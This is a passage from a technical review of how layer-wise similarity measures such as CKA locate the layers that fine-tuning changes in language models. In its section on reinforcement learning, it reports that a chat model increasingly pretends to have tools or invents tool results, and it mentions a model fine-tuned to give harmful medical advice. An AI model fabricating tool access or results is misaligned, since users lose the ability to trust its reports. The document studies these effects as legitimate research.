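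A comparison of two models has the same problem at the level before the first layer. The problem also affects decoders if every prompt ends with the same template token. Using a decoder's first token is worse, because that token never receives information from later ones. If all texts start with the same token, its activation is identical for every text at every layer. Averaging over tokens or leaving out the affected level avoids the problem.

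### Why too few inputs push CKA towards 1

A short calculation shows how high the standard, uncorrected CKA formula scores unrelated activations. Suppose every entry of $X$ and $Y$ is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the number of dimensions, meaning coordinates. A good measure should return about 0 for these activations.

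The numerator of CKA is the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs. For two different inputs, $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ are unrelated and as often negative as positive, so their products average to zero. On the diagonal, $K_{ii}$ and $L_{ii}$ are the squared lengths of two activations, each about $p$, so the $n$ diagonal products add up to about $np^2$.

The denominator contains the sum of $K_{ij}^2$, and the matching sum for $L$ is about the same. The diagonal again contributes about $np^2$. There are roughly $n^2$ other entries, each with an average square of $p$, and they contribute $n^2p$. Therefore

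$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{p+n} .$$

With 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, this is $4096/4296$, or about 0.95. Murphy and colleagues cite an approximation for two matrices of equal width, $p/(p+n+1)$, which gives almost the same value.

In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the bias flattens the profile. Suppose the fine-tuned activations are a mixture of the base activations and unrelated noise. The same calculation gives

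$$1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{uncorrected}} \approx \frac{n}{n+p}\,\big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}\big),$$

where the true value is the one that unlimited inputs would give. With 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, less than a twentieth of the change is visible, and a layer whose true CKA is 0.5 scores 0.98.

### Why real activations are less affected

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal component (the principal components are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance), the effective number of dimensions is

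$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

and $p_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $p$ in both formulas. It equals the number of coordinates only if the variance is the same in every direction. If a single direction holds half of the variance, $p_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed 4, however many coordinates there are.

| Inputs | Uncorrected CKA of unrelated activations, 4,096 effective dimensions | Same, 50 effective dimensions |
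|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The drawback of a low effective dimension is that the score depends almost entirely on a few directions. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) describes very wide or deep image networks in which long runs of layers look nearly identical under CKA. In those layers, one principal component holds much of the variance, and the high scores reflect the alignment of that component across layers.

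The effective dimension can also differ between layers of the same model, which can create a false dip in the plot. Suppose two layers each have a true CKA of 0.9. With 200 inputs, if the first has 50 effective dimensions and the second has 1,000, their uncorrected scores are 0.92 and 0.98. A reader of the plot would conclude that the first layer had changed much more.

### The corrected estimator

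The inflation comes from the diagonal, so the correction removes it. Let $K^{\circ}$ and $L^{\circ}$ be the tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let $r_i$ and $s_i$ be the sums of their $i$-th rows. Then compute

$$\mathcal{H}(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}K^{\circ}_{ij}L^{\circ}_{ij} + \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\sum_i s_i}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i r_i s_i\right]$$

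and

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\mathcal{H}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{H}(K,K)\,\mathcal{H}(L,L)}} .$$

The second and third terms in the brackets do the centring. $\mathcal{H}$ is an unbiased estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and the ratio is very nearly unbiased. The corrected score can range from $-1$ to 1, and a value slightly below 0 means that the estimator detected no similarity.

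*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses this estimator to make CKA independent of batch size. It averages each $\mathcal{H}$ over many small batches before taking the ratio. Batches are unnecessary with 500 inputs, since each table has just 250,000 entries. They become useful if the analyst treats every token as a separate input, because with 100,000 tokens each table would have ten billion entries.

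There is little reason ever to use the uncorrected version. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies the correction even with 25,000 inputs and at most 2,048 dimensions, where the bias is small. It also tests the correction by shuffling the rows of one matrix so that each activation is paired with the wrong input. The corrected score should then drop to about 0, and in that study it was at most 0.00054. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled brain recordings this way before comparing them with image networks, the uncorrected score hardly changed.

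*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) covers both the bias from using a limited number of inputs and the further bias neuroscientists face because they record only some of the neurons. An analyst comparing two language models can record every coordinate, so only the number of inputs matters.

### Checking a dip

Without running more forward passes, the analyst can check how much the profile depends on the particular texts by recomputing it on many random halves of the probe set and plotting the spread at each layer. Each half should contain no repeated texts. The standard bootstrap draws inputs with replacement, and two copies of the same text bring back the kind of always-positive term that the correction removed.

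A second measure, whitened CKA, takes just as little compute. It rescales every coordinate to the same variance before computing CKA. Ciaperoni and colleagues added it after finding that linear CKA was lowest at the very last layer in their three larger models, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. Rescaling moved the lowest score to layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the lowest score stayed at the last layer in Qwen2.5 14B. The weakness of rescaling is that it gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as all the others. When the two versions disagree, the answer depends on a handful of coordinates, and the analyst should look at those.

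Paraphrasing the prompts tests whether the dip depends on their wording, and repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds tests whether it depends on chance in the training. Ciaperoni and colleagues did both with their smallest model, using three seeds, and the profiles correlated at 0.99 in each case. This is only somewhat reassuring, because their profile was nearly flat except in the last three layers, and any two curves with that shape will correlate strongly. Checking whether the same layer has the lowest similarity each time is more informative.

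A fixed threshold is especially misleading with uncorrected scores. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares a model's activations with and without a system prompt, and counts a layer as affected if its average CKA is below 0.95. If someone applied that rule to uncorrected scores from 200 inputs, two unrelated layers with 4,096 effective dimensions could count as unaffected. For its follow-up experiments, the paper takes the five lowest-scoring and five highest-scoring layers. Such a ranking carries over to other models more easily than a fixed threshold does.

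### The control fine-tune

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, because the model adapts to the format, length and subject of the new texts. Some of the dip in a profile may come from this drift. To measure it, the analyst runs a control fine-tune, training a second copy of the base model in the same way on data that lack only the property of interest.

Ciaperoni and colleagues call their control model a placebo. They trained it with the same LoRA settings as the harmful model, but on correct medical advice, so the two models differed only in the quality of the advice. They used it to test whether the change in behaviour and the effects of activation patching were specific to the bad advice. The placebo showed no significant change in how often it recommended urgent care.

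The same model can serve as a baseline for the similarity profile. At each layer, the analyst subtracts the change in the control from the change in the model under study:

$$\Delta_\ell = \big[1-\mathrm{CKA}_\ell(\text{base},\text{fine-tuned})\big] - \big[1-\mathrm{CKA}_\ell(\text{base},\text{control})\big].$$

Suppose similarity falls to 0.97 at layer 31 in both the fine-tuned model and the control, but at layer 20 it falls to 0.98 in the fine-tuned model and stays at 0.999 in the control. Layer 20 is the better place to look for the property of interest, even though the dip at layer 31 is deeper.

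Subtraction can miss a change, because two models can be equally far from the base model in different ways. The analyst should therefore also score the fine-tuned model directly against the control. A second control trained with a different seed helps in judging that score, because the difference between the two controls shows how much variation comes from chance.

Outside auditors often can't train a control because they don't have the training data or settings. They can use another public fine-tune of the same base model instead, but it will probably differ in data, training length and learning rate, so it gives only a rough idea of normal drift.

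### What it costs

In the running example, one probe set requires 1,000 forward passes, 500 for each model. Each model processes about 100,000 tokens. Saving one activation per text at all 33 levels takes about half a gigabyte at 32-bit precision.

Crosscoders need far more data than the first pass. Minder and colleagues trained each of theirs on a single layer, going twice through at least 100 million tokens of web and chat text, which is at least a thousand times as many as the first pass uses. For Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that collecting the activations takes 8 hours per model on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and that training each crosscoder takes another 10 hours on an older A100. At the same collection speed, a model of that size would process 100,000 tokens in under half a minute. Storing one layer's activations from both models for 100 million tokens would take nearly a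 terabyte, even at 16-bit precision.

Other recent crosscoders use similar amounts of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of two models. Kassem and colleagues use about 200 million tokens and one middle layer, and also had to generate answers to 200,000 prompts.

A crosscoder takes more computation and may still miss the change. Kassem and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because small and rare changes hardly affect the error that training minimises. They designed their own version to give those changes more weight.

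Most of the compute in a careful first pass goes to training the extra models. With three seeds each for the fine-tuned model and the control, an analyst who already has one fine-tuned model must train five more. Running all seven models, including the base model, takes only 3,500 forward passes. It therefore makes sense to start with random halves, shuffled rows and a second measure, which reuse the saved activations, and to train more models only if the dip holds up under those checks.

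## Which layers change most in fine-tuned language models?

In most published comparisons, the layers of a fine-tuned model become less similar to those of the base model towards the output. Studies of BERT and related models from 2020 and 2021 found this pattern, although the depth at which similarity starts to fall depends on the task and the architecture. Studies of generative models from 2025 and 2026 are less consistent. In at least one case the early and middle layers changed most, and some of the studies measure how much a model changed but not where.

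A similarity profile narrows the search only if some layer stands out from its neighbours. If similarity stays high up to layer 7 and then drops steeply, the analyst can examine that boundary. If similarity falls by about the same amount at every layer, the top layer scores lowest only because it comes last, and the profile gives little reason to examine one layer over another.

### BERT on three tasks

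The early studies used encoders with 12 to 24 layers, which are small by today's standards. Researchers added a new output layer for a single task, such as classifying pairs of sentences, and then trained the whole network briefly. Chatbot developers usually keep the original output layer and train on many kinds of text. The BERT results show what can vary between profiles, but a current model's profile may therefore look quite different.

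Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three tasks. In dependency parsing, the model works out which word each word in a sentence depends on. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it marks the part of a passage that answers a question. They then ran Wikipedia sentences through the base model and each fine-tuned model, and compared the models' representations using cosine RSA.

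The MNLI model changed least. Its second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base model, so the scores give little indication of where fine-tuning changed it below the last layer. The SQuAD model's similarity to the base model stayed high through layer 7 and then dropped steeply, which gives a fairly clear boundary. The parsing model began to diverge as early as layers 4 and 5. The last layer is a special case because its activations depend heavily on the form of the answer.

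These differences are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Merchant and colleagues pre-trained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on all three tasks and averaged the results. The MNLI score of 0.84 had a spread of only 0.02.

The parsing result is surprising because earlier work had found that BERT's pre-trained activations already contain much of the information a parser needs. Merchant and colleagues investigated it with a structural probe, a linear map trained so that distances between words' activations match their distances in the parse tree. The parsing model scored higher on the probe than the base model from about layer 5, close to where the RSA similarity between the two models starts to drop. Merchant and colleagues suspect that computing a parse tree takes several successive layers.

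The fine-tuned models lost little linguistic information, even where similarity changed a lot. The same study tested each model for eight kinds of this information, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). No score fell by more than three points in any of the three fine-tuned models.

### Did the layers that changed need to change?

Merchant and colleagues then froze the lowest layers at their pre-trained values and fine-tuned only the rest. As they froze more layers, performance fell first on parsing. On SQuAD, it fell significantly once three or fewer layers could change, which fits the steep drop in the similarity profile after layer 7. On MNLI, it did not fall until the freezing reached the last two layers.

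They also fine-tuned copies of BERT with the upper layers removed. According to the text, three layers were enough for comparable performance on MNLI and five on SQuAD, but the plot's caption gives layer 6 for both. Parsing needed more layers.

These tests show that the lower layers did not have to change much for MNLI and SQuAD. Freezing the upper layers instead tests whether those had to change. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT and with XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns to predict tokens in random order. They used MNLI and three other tasks: SST-2 (judging whether a sentence is positive or negative), QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same).

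Their comparison used linear CKA and showed the largest change in the top layers of both models. This agrees with the result from Merchant and colleagues, who used cosine RSA, a measure that is sensitive to constant shifts in the activations. Because CKA ignores such shifts, the agreement makes it unlikely that fine-tuning merely shifted all the top-layer activations in one direction. Attention patterns, meaning how strongly each token draws on each of the others, also changed most in the top layers.

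The freezing results look rather different:

| Model and frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| BERT, bottom six | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| BERT, top six | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |
| XLNet, none | 93.92 | 85.97 | 90.35 | 90.55 |
| XLNet, bottom six | 93.92 | 85.64 | 90.99 | 89.02 |
| XLNet, top six | 93.12 | 84.84 | 87.88 | 90.75 |

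Freezing BERT's bottom six layers during fine-tuning lowered its scores by at most 0.3 points. Freezing the top six, where most of the change normally happens, lowered them by up to 1.5 points. XLNet's scores fell by up to 2.5 points when its top layers were frozen, but on QQP, freezing its bottom layers lowered the score more. The table doesn't show the spread across training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

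When every layer is free to change, the top layers change most, but changing the lower layers instead can give nearly the same score. A similarity profile shows where one training run changed the model, and another run could have solved the task by changing different layers.

### The same task in different architectures

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned three models on MNLI with identical settings: BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which learns by spotting words that another network has replaced. They ran 5,000 general English sentences through each model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the activations over tokens and computed cosine RSA between the two versions.

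Fine-tuning changed mainly the top layers of BERT and ELECTRA, and ELECTRA changed only slightly overall. XLNet changed drastically, and its higher layers changed much more than those of the other two models. The same differences appeared after fine-tuning on SST-2 and on CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical.

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the layers contained before fine-tuning. Pre-trained XLNet holds most of its linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA holds it in later ones. XLNet's upper layers would then have less information to preserve, so they could change more. As evidence, they trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations and found that fine-tuning substantially improved XLNet's scores in the second half of the network. The idea is plausible, but the three models also differ in architecture and pre-training,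 and the researchers did not vary any of these factors separately.

A dip in similarity of a given size in the late layers may be ordinary in one model family and unusual in another. An analyst needs to compare the model with other fine-tuned versions of the same base model to tell which.

### Two blocks of layers

The clearest boundary in the encoder studies comes from comparing a fine-tuned model's layers with one another. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) did this in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, and also compared each fine-tuned model with its base model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on twelve tasks each, then computed CKA on each task's validation examples. They used the activations of the classifier token, whose final activation goes into the output layer.

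In almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model, the layers formed an early block and a late block. Layers within each block were highly similar, but the two blocks were not similar to each other. In ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, a task like MNLI, the early block covered roughly the first 10 layers and the late block the other 14. The early block resembled the base model, but the late block resembled none of the base model's layers. Before fine-tuning, similarity between ALBERT's layers had declined only gradually with the distance between them.

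That puts the change at the boundary between two neighbouring layers, which is much more specific than "near the top". It also seems reproducible, since two ALBERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds had similar late layers. An analyst who has saved the activations for an ordinary profile can make the same comparison without more forward passes.

Using the classifier token probably made the border sharper, because that token carries the answer and fine-tuning acts on it most directly. Merchant and colleagues sampled 5,000 tokens from all positions, and few of those would have been classifier tokens. Their MNLI model also answers from the classifier token, so the score of 0.84 may understate how much the activations used to produce the answer had changed.

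ALBERT shares its weights between layers, so fine-tuning changes the weights of early and late layers in the same way. Yet its early activations stayed close to the base model's, while its late ones did not. The border between them therefore marks the depth at which the effects of the same weight changes became large enough to reorganise the activations, rather than where the weights changed.

Phang and colleagues also removed layers after fine-tuning, by passing an intermediate layer's activation straight to the output layer. With its top four layers removed and no retraining, RoBERTa fine-tuned on Yelp reviews scored 95.5, compared with 96.1 for the full model. The top layers differed greatly from those in the base model but added almost nothing to the score.

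The changed activations still mattered. When Phang and colleagues trained a new output layer on the base model's intermediate activations instead, performance was far worse. The useful change had already happened before the activations reached the top four layers. For RoBERTa on Yelp, the start of the late block would be a better place to look than the layer with the lowest similarity.

Skipping one layer of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model often made little difference, but skipping the first layer badly hurt performance on several tasks. The first layer typically changes least in fine-tuning, so a model can depend heavily on a layer that shows little change in a similarity comparison.

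In ELECTRA, by contrast, the fine-tuned layers formed no clear blocks in most tasks, and performance fell quickly when Phang and colleagues removed even one or two layers from the top. Fayyaz and colleagues had found that ELECTRA changes less than XLNet. Together, the two studies suggest that the size of the change in a model's top layers is a poor indicator of how much the model relies on them.

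### Generative models after reinforcement learning

Changes in late layers also appear in generative models, such as the speech model in *ParaBridge* and most of the medical-advice models that Ciaperoni and colleagues trained. However, a few coordinates dominated the result for the medical models.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, to use tools it did not have, such as one for looking up a restaurant's address. The model pretended to have the tool or made up the result in 35 per cent of cases before further training and in 90 per cent after reinforcement learning on tool-use problems. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics also raised the rate, even though that training involved no tools.

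When the inputs were mathematics problems, CKA between the model fine-tuned on mathematics and its base model stayed above 0.9 at every layer. When the inputs were requests for tools, CKA fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. An analyst who examined only the last few layers would have missed the largest changes.

For the tool-use model, an appendix plots separate similarity curves for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. All three fall smoothly with depth, and the MLP curve is slightly lower than the attention curve. Because no curve drops sharply at a particular layer, they do not show where the change begins. Yin and colleagues attribute this to drift in the residual stream, which feeds both the attention and MLP blocks.

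The next part of the same appendix describes the residual-stream curve for this pair of models differently. It reports a sharp drop in the first few layers, to about 0.86–0.88, for both tool requests and mathematics problems, rather than a smooth decline with depth. These two descriptions of the same comparison are hard to reconcile. Neither has one late layer standing out, but the study is weak evidence for anything more precise about the curve's shape.

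The study also gives no similarity profile for a control model, though Yin and colleagues had a suitable one. They had trained another copy on the same tool-use problems, with the same reward and settings, but without requiring it to write out its reasoning first. This copy invented tools in only 41 per cent of cases. Subtracting its profile from the main model's could have shown which layers changed because of the reasoning rather than because of tool training in general.

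Yin and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell correct responses from invented ones, using the activations of a model after reinforcement learning. Classifiers using the residual stream were most accurate from layer 20 upwards, at more than 14 percentage points above chance. Those using attention outputs averaged only two points above chance, and those using MLP outputs four. The late layers were thus the best guide to whether a response was invented, although the early and middle layers differed most from the base model on tool requests. An analyst would need to decide whether to look for changes from the base model or signs that a response was invented before choosing a layer.

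### How the probe inputs affect the result

Merchant and colleagues compared BERT with one model fine-tuned on MNLI and another on SQuAD. Both fine-tuned models diverged from BERT mainly in the top layers whatever the input, but the divergence was much larger on text from the task than on Wikipedia sentences.

Neither memorisation nor the paired format of the task inputs explains this result. Scores on the training examples were about the same as on held-out examples, which rules out memorisation. MNLI and SQuAD inputs come in pairs, such as a question and a passage, whereas the Wikipedia inputs were single sentences, but using only one half of each pair gave similar trends.

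By contrast, Yin and colleagues' mathematics model stayed close to the base model on mathematics, which it had trained on, but moved away from it on tool requests. In their tool-use model, the similarity curves for the two kinds of input were nearly the same. Testing the mathematics model only on mathematics would have shown a nearly unchanged network and missed the tool requests, on which its behaviour had become worse.

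The gap between 0.9 and 0.75 may partly reflect differences between the two sets of texts that affect CKA. Here too, a control model tested on both sets would have helped show how much the texts contribute. Yin and colleagues do not report the number of inputs or the token position used for their profiles.

One possible reason for the contrast with BERT is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The base model already gives those answers a reasonable probability, so it may need to change only slightly on the training task. This would explain the high similarity on mathematics but not the large change on tool requests.

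### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of the training method more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. For the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. They also stayed closer to the base model on unrelated text, with a CKNNA score of 0.94 against 0.56. Because there is only one score for each method, these results do not show which layers changed.

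The difference seems to come more from the training answers than from the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own answers preserved old abilities better than the two that used fixed answers from elsewhere. Also using wrong answers as negative examples made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning on answers generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning. An auditor comparing two profiles should therefore ask where the training answers came from, as well as which method the developer used.

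Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the activation change was a poor predictor of how much a model forgot. In a small three-layer network trained on images of digits and clothing, it explained 52 to 55 per cent of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured activation change. The best predictor was KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. Measured on the new task, KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in this network and 71 per cent in the language models.

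Comparing the weights directly can also mislead. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the effect in their own models to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that often rounds very small updates away. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, performance was identical, but the updates were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

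*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with the models they came from. Four had been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides the reward, for instance by checking a final answer. The fifth, Qwen3-0.6B, was the example of supervised fine-tuning.

They used linear CKA to compare the overall arrangement of the activations and nearest-neighbour overlap to compare the local arrangement. To compute the overlap, they listed each token's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, then divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. If $k$ is 10 and the lists share six neighbours, the overlap is $6/14$, or about 0.43.

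Reinforcement learning reportedly preserved the overall arrangement of the representations but reshuffled local neighbourhoods, while supervised fine-tuning distorted both. Long reinforcement learning also made the coordinates drift. These findings concern kinds of change rather than particular layers, but they imply that a flat CKA profile after reinforcement learning does not rule out considerable local reorganisation.

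The overall arrangement mattered when Chan and colleagues trained each model further to produce embeddings, which are vectors used to search and group texts. On a multilingual benchmark, the versions built from the four models trained with reinforcement learning scored within 0.2 points of those built from their base models. The version built from Qwen3-0.6B scored 41.5, while the one built from its base model scored 53.5, although the Qwen3-0.6B version did about one point better on code. Qwen3-0.6B was the only supervised model compared with its base, so this contrast may reflect how its developers trained it rather than supervised fine-tuning in general.

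The two studies of reinforcement learning appear to conflict. Chan and colleagues found that it reshuffled local neighbourhoods, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues reported a score of 0.94 on CKNNA, a measure that focuses on close neighbours. The studies used different models and texts, but their formulas could also explain the conflict. Nearest-neighbour overlap falls whenever a token loses one of its old neighbours. CKNNA, as Shenfeld and colleagues define it, can stay high because it leaves out neighbours that have drifted apart.

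## Why do the late layers usually show the largest change?

Similarity to the base model usually falls towards the output, as in the BERT studies. Fine-tuning may add new computation in the late layers, or it may simply move their weights further than those of early layers. Each layer may also pass on the differences it receives and add to them, so the last layer would differ most even if training changed every layer equally. All three explanations can be true at once, but only the first is a good reason to look in the late layers for a new behaviour.

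### How a difference accumulates

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ in the base model and $h'_\ell$ the same in the fine-tuned model. Write $f_\ell$ and $f'_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the stream in each model. The difference between the models after layer $\ell$ is $\delta_\ell = h'_\ell - h_\ell$, and

$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + f'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

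The last two terms differ for two reasons, because both the layer's weights and its input may have changed. To separate them, we add and subtract $f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})$, which is the output of the base layer when it receives the fine-tuned model's input:

$$\delta_\ell = \underbrace{\delta_{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{base layer's response}} + \underbrace{f'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})}_{\text{layer's own changed weights}} .$$

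This equation is exact. To compute the own-weights part, the analyst runs the fine-tuned model and saves its residual stream before every layer, at all token positions because attention uses them all. They then feed each saved state into the corresponding base layer and subtract that layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) use this calculation in *TuCo* and say it takes about two forward passes per prompt. The response part also requires an ordinary run of the base model.

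With LoRA, the base layer is the fine-tuned layer with its adapter switched off. For a single weight matrix, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the adapter adds $\Delta W z$, where $z$ is the matrix's input. It splits this vector into an average shared by all inputs and a remainder specific to each one. Linear CKA removes the shared part of any difference, so it's worth looking at both parts.

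Nuti and colleagues sum the own-weights parts over all layers to estimate how much fine-tuning contributed to a response. They tested Llama 2 7B on prompts containing example refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the difference between the two models' final activations fell at first, while the estimated contribution of fine-tuning grew. The total difference at a layer can therefore be a poor measure of how much the changed weights contribute.

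The swap can also be reversed by running the fine-tuned layer on the base model's input. *FeatCal* (2026) takes this approach with models made by merging several fine-tuned ones. It measures a layer's own mismatch on the reference model's input and passes the inherited difference through the altered layer. The two swaps give different results when a layer's new weights have a larger or smaller effect on the fine-tuned model's activations than on the base model's.

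### A model with only layer 3 trained

Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1,000, and each layer of the base model adds 20 per cent of its input. A developer then fine-tunes only layer 3, which now adds 30 per cent.

| Layer | Base | Fine-tuned | Inherited | Base layer's response | Own weights | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
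| 2 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1,872 | 0 | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| 4 | 2,073.6 | 2,246.4 | 144 | 28.8 | 0 | 172.8 |
| 5 | 2,488.3 | 2,695.7 | 172.8 | 34.6 | 0 | 207.4 |

The two models match exactly before layer 3 and differ at every layer after it. Layer 5 shows the largest difference although its weights never changed, and only the own-weights column points to layer 3.

But a difference that only persists through later layers doesn't make a similarity profile fall. In the example, the difference is 8.3 per cent of the base value at layers 3, 4 and 5. If layers 4 and 5 had added the same fixed amounts in both models, the difference would have stayed at 144 while its share fell to 5.8 per cent. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the average length of residual stream vectors does increase across layers. So relative change keeps rising only if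 later layers amplify the difference, or add their own changes, faster than the stream grows.

Amplification can be strong even when each layer contributes little. Suppose every layer's own weights add a difference of size $\varepsilon$, and the base layer's response is at most $\lambda$ times the inherited difference. Then

$$\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert \le (1+\lambda)\lVert\delta_{\ell-1}\rVert + \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert\delta_L\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+\lambda)^L - 1}{\lambda}.$$

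With 32 layers and $\lambda = 0.1$, the upper limit is about $201\,\varepsilon$, compared with $32\,\varepsilon$ if the layers passed differences on without amplifying them. The actual difference can be smaller because contributions can point in different directions and cancel.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a case close to the toy model. One version of its 48-layer model learns by updating a lookup table that the model reads at layer 2, while the mixture-of-experts blocks (the counterpart of ordinary MLPs) stay frozen. Activations did not change at layer 1 and changed by less than 10 per cent through layer 25. On mathematics text, the output of the last frozen block changed by 74.5 per cent, although its input changed by only 22.2 per cent. Other versions used LoRA at every layer. In one of these, the change on mathematics fell from 139 per cent at layer 36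 to 100 per cent at layer 48, so later layers can evidently shrink a difference as well as amplify it.

A vision model gives a rougher example of small changes adding up. *ViT-AdaLA* (2026) replaced the attention in each layer with a kind that needs less compute. The errors of the separate layers summed to 0.35, but the error at the final output was 2.28 when the attention in every layer was replaced. The two figures come from different points in the network, so their ratio doesn't measure how much the errors were amplified.

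Depth also matters because each layer's output tends to be a smaller part of the stream in a deeper model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the average ratio of a layer's output length to the length of the whole stream falls from 0.54 in a 12-layer model to 0.18 in a 64-layer one. If fine-tuning replaced an average layer's output in the 64-layer model with an unrelated vector of the same length, the stream would change by only about a quarter of its length. A larger difference at the late layers of a model that deep probably comes from changes in many layers.

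### Change across 240 fine-tuning runs

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) is the broadest test of the pattern so far, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, and the others were Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, and RWKV, a recurrent network.

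For each run, Billa passed 290 probe inputs about mathematics and relations through the model before and after training and averaged the activations over tokens. He computed normalised Procrustes distance and linear CKA at seven depths, from 10 to 100 per cent of the way through the layers, and fitted a straight line to the seven values. A positive slope means that change tends to increase towards the output.

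Some runs continued the model's original task of predicting the next token or a hidden one. Others used what Billa calls contrastive objectives, which train a model to give two versions of the same sentence similar vectors. He tried five ordinary training setups, including LoRA and freezing the bottom half of the layers. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs and close to zero in the other. Further runs on six larger models also gave positive slopes. For BERT, the objectives ranked in the same order by slope when the probe inputs were random Wikipedia sentences.

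A profile can have a positive slope even when the largest change comes well before the output. In Pythia-160m trained with the contrastive objective SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at 10 per cent depth, peaked at 1.18 at 40 per cent and fell to 0.57 at the output, yet the fitted slope was 0.42. An appendix describes 189 of the profiles as rising steadily or nearly so, which this run contradicts.

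The runs with frozen layers show that layers can inherit changes from earlier parts of the model. In BERT trained to predict hidden words, the distance was 0.058, 0.082 and 0.090 at the first three depths, all within the frozen half. The difference presumably entered through the token embeddings, which come before the first layer, and the frozen layers then amplified it. In GPT-2 trained to predict the next token, the distance shrank from 0.091 to 0.016 across the same depths.

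### Do larger weight updates explain it?

Training can change late weights more than early ones. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) fine-tuned a transformer trained on orbital trajectories and divided the size of each block's weight change by the size of its original weights. The ratio was below 0.02 in blocks 0 to 4 and above 0.10 in blocks 5 to 10.

Billa suspects that late layers change more because they are closer to the output, where the training error arises, and so receive larger gradients. His optimiser, AdamW, weakens the link between gradient size and the size of the change, because it divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. However, his standard setup also gave each layer a learning rate 5 per cent lower than that of the layer above, so in a 24-layer model the bottom layer's rate would be about 31 per cent of the top layer's. The difference in learning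 rates can't be the whole explanation, because runs with one learning rate for all layers also had positive slopes.

To test the idea, Billa added a control that he calls equal-step. After each optimiser step, it rescales every layer's update $\Delta W_\ell$ so that

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert} = 0.001 .$$

Each layer's weights then move by a thousandth of their norm, in the direction the optimiser moved them. If larger updates in the later layers were the only cause of the slope, the slope should disappear.

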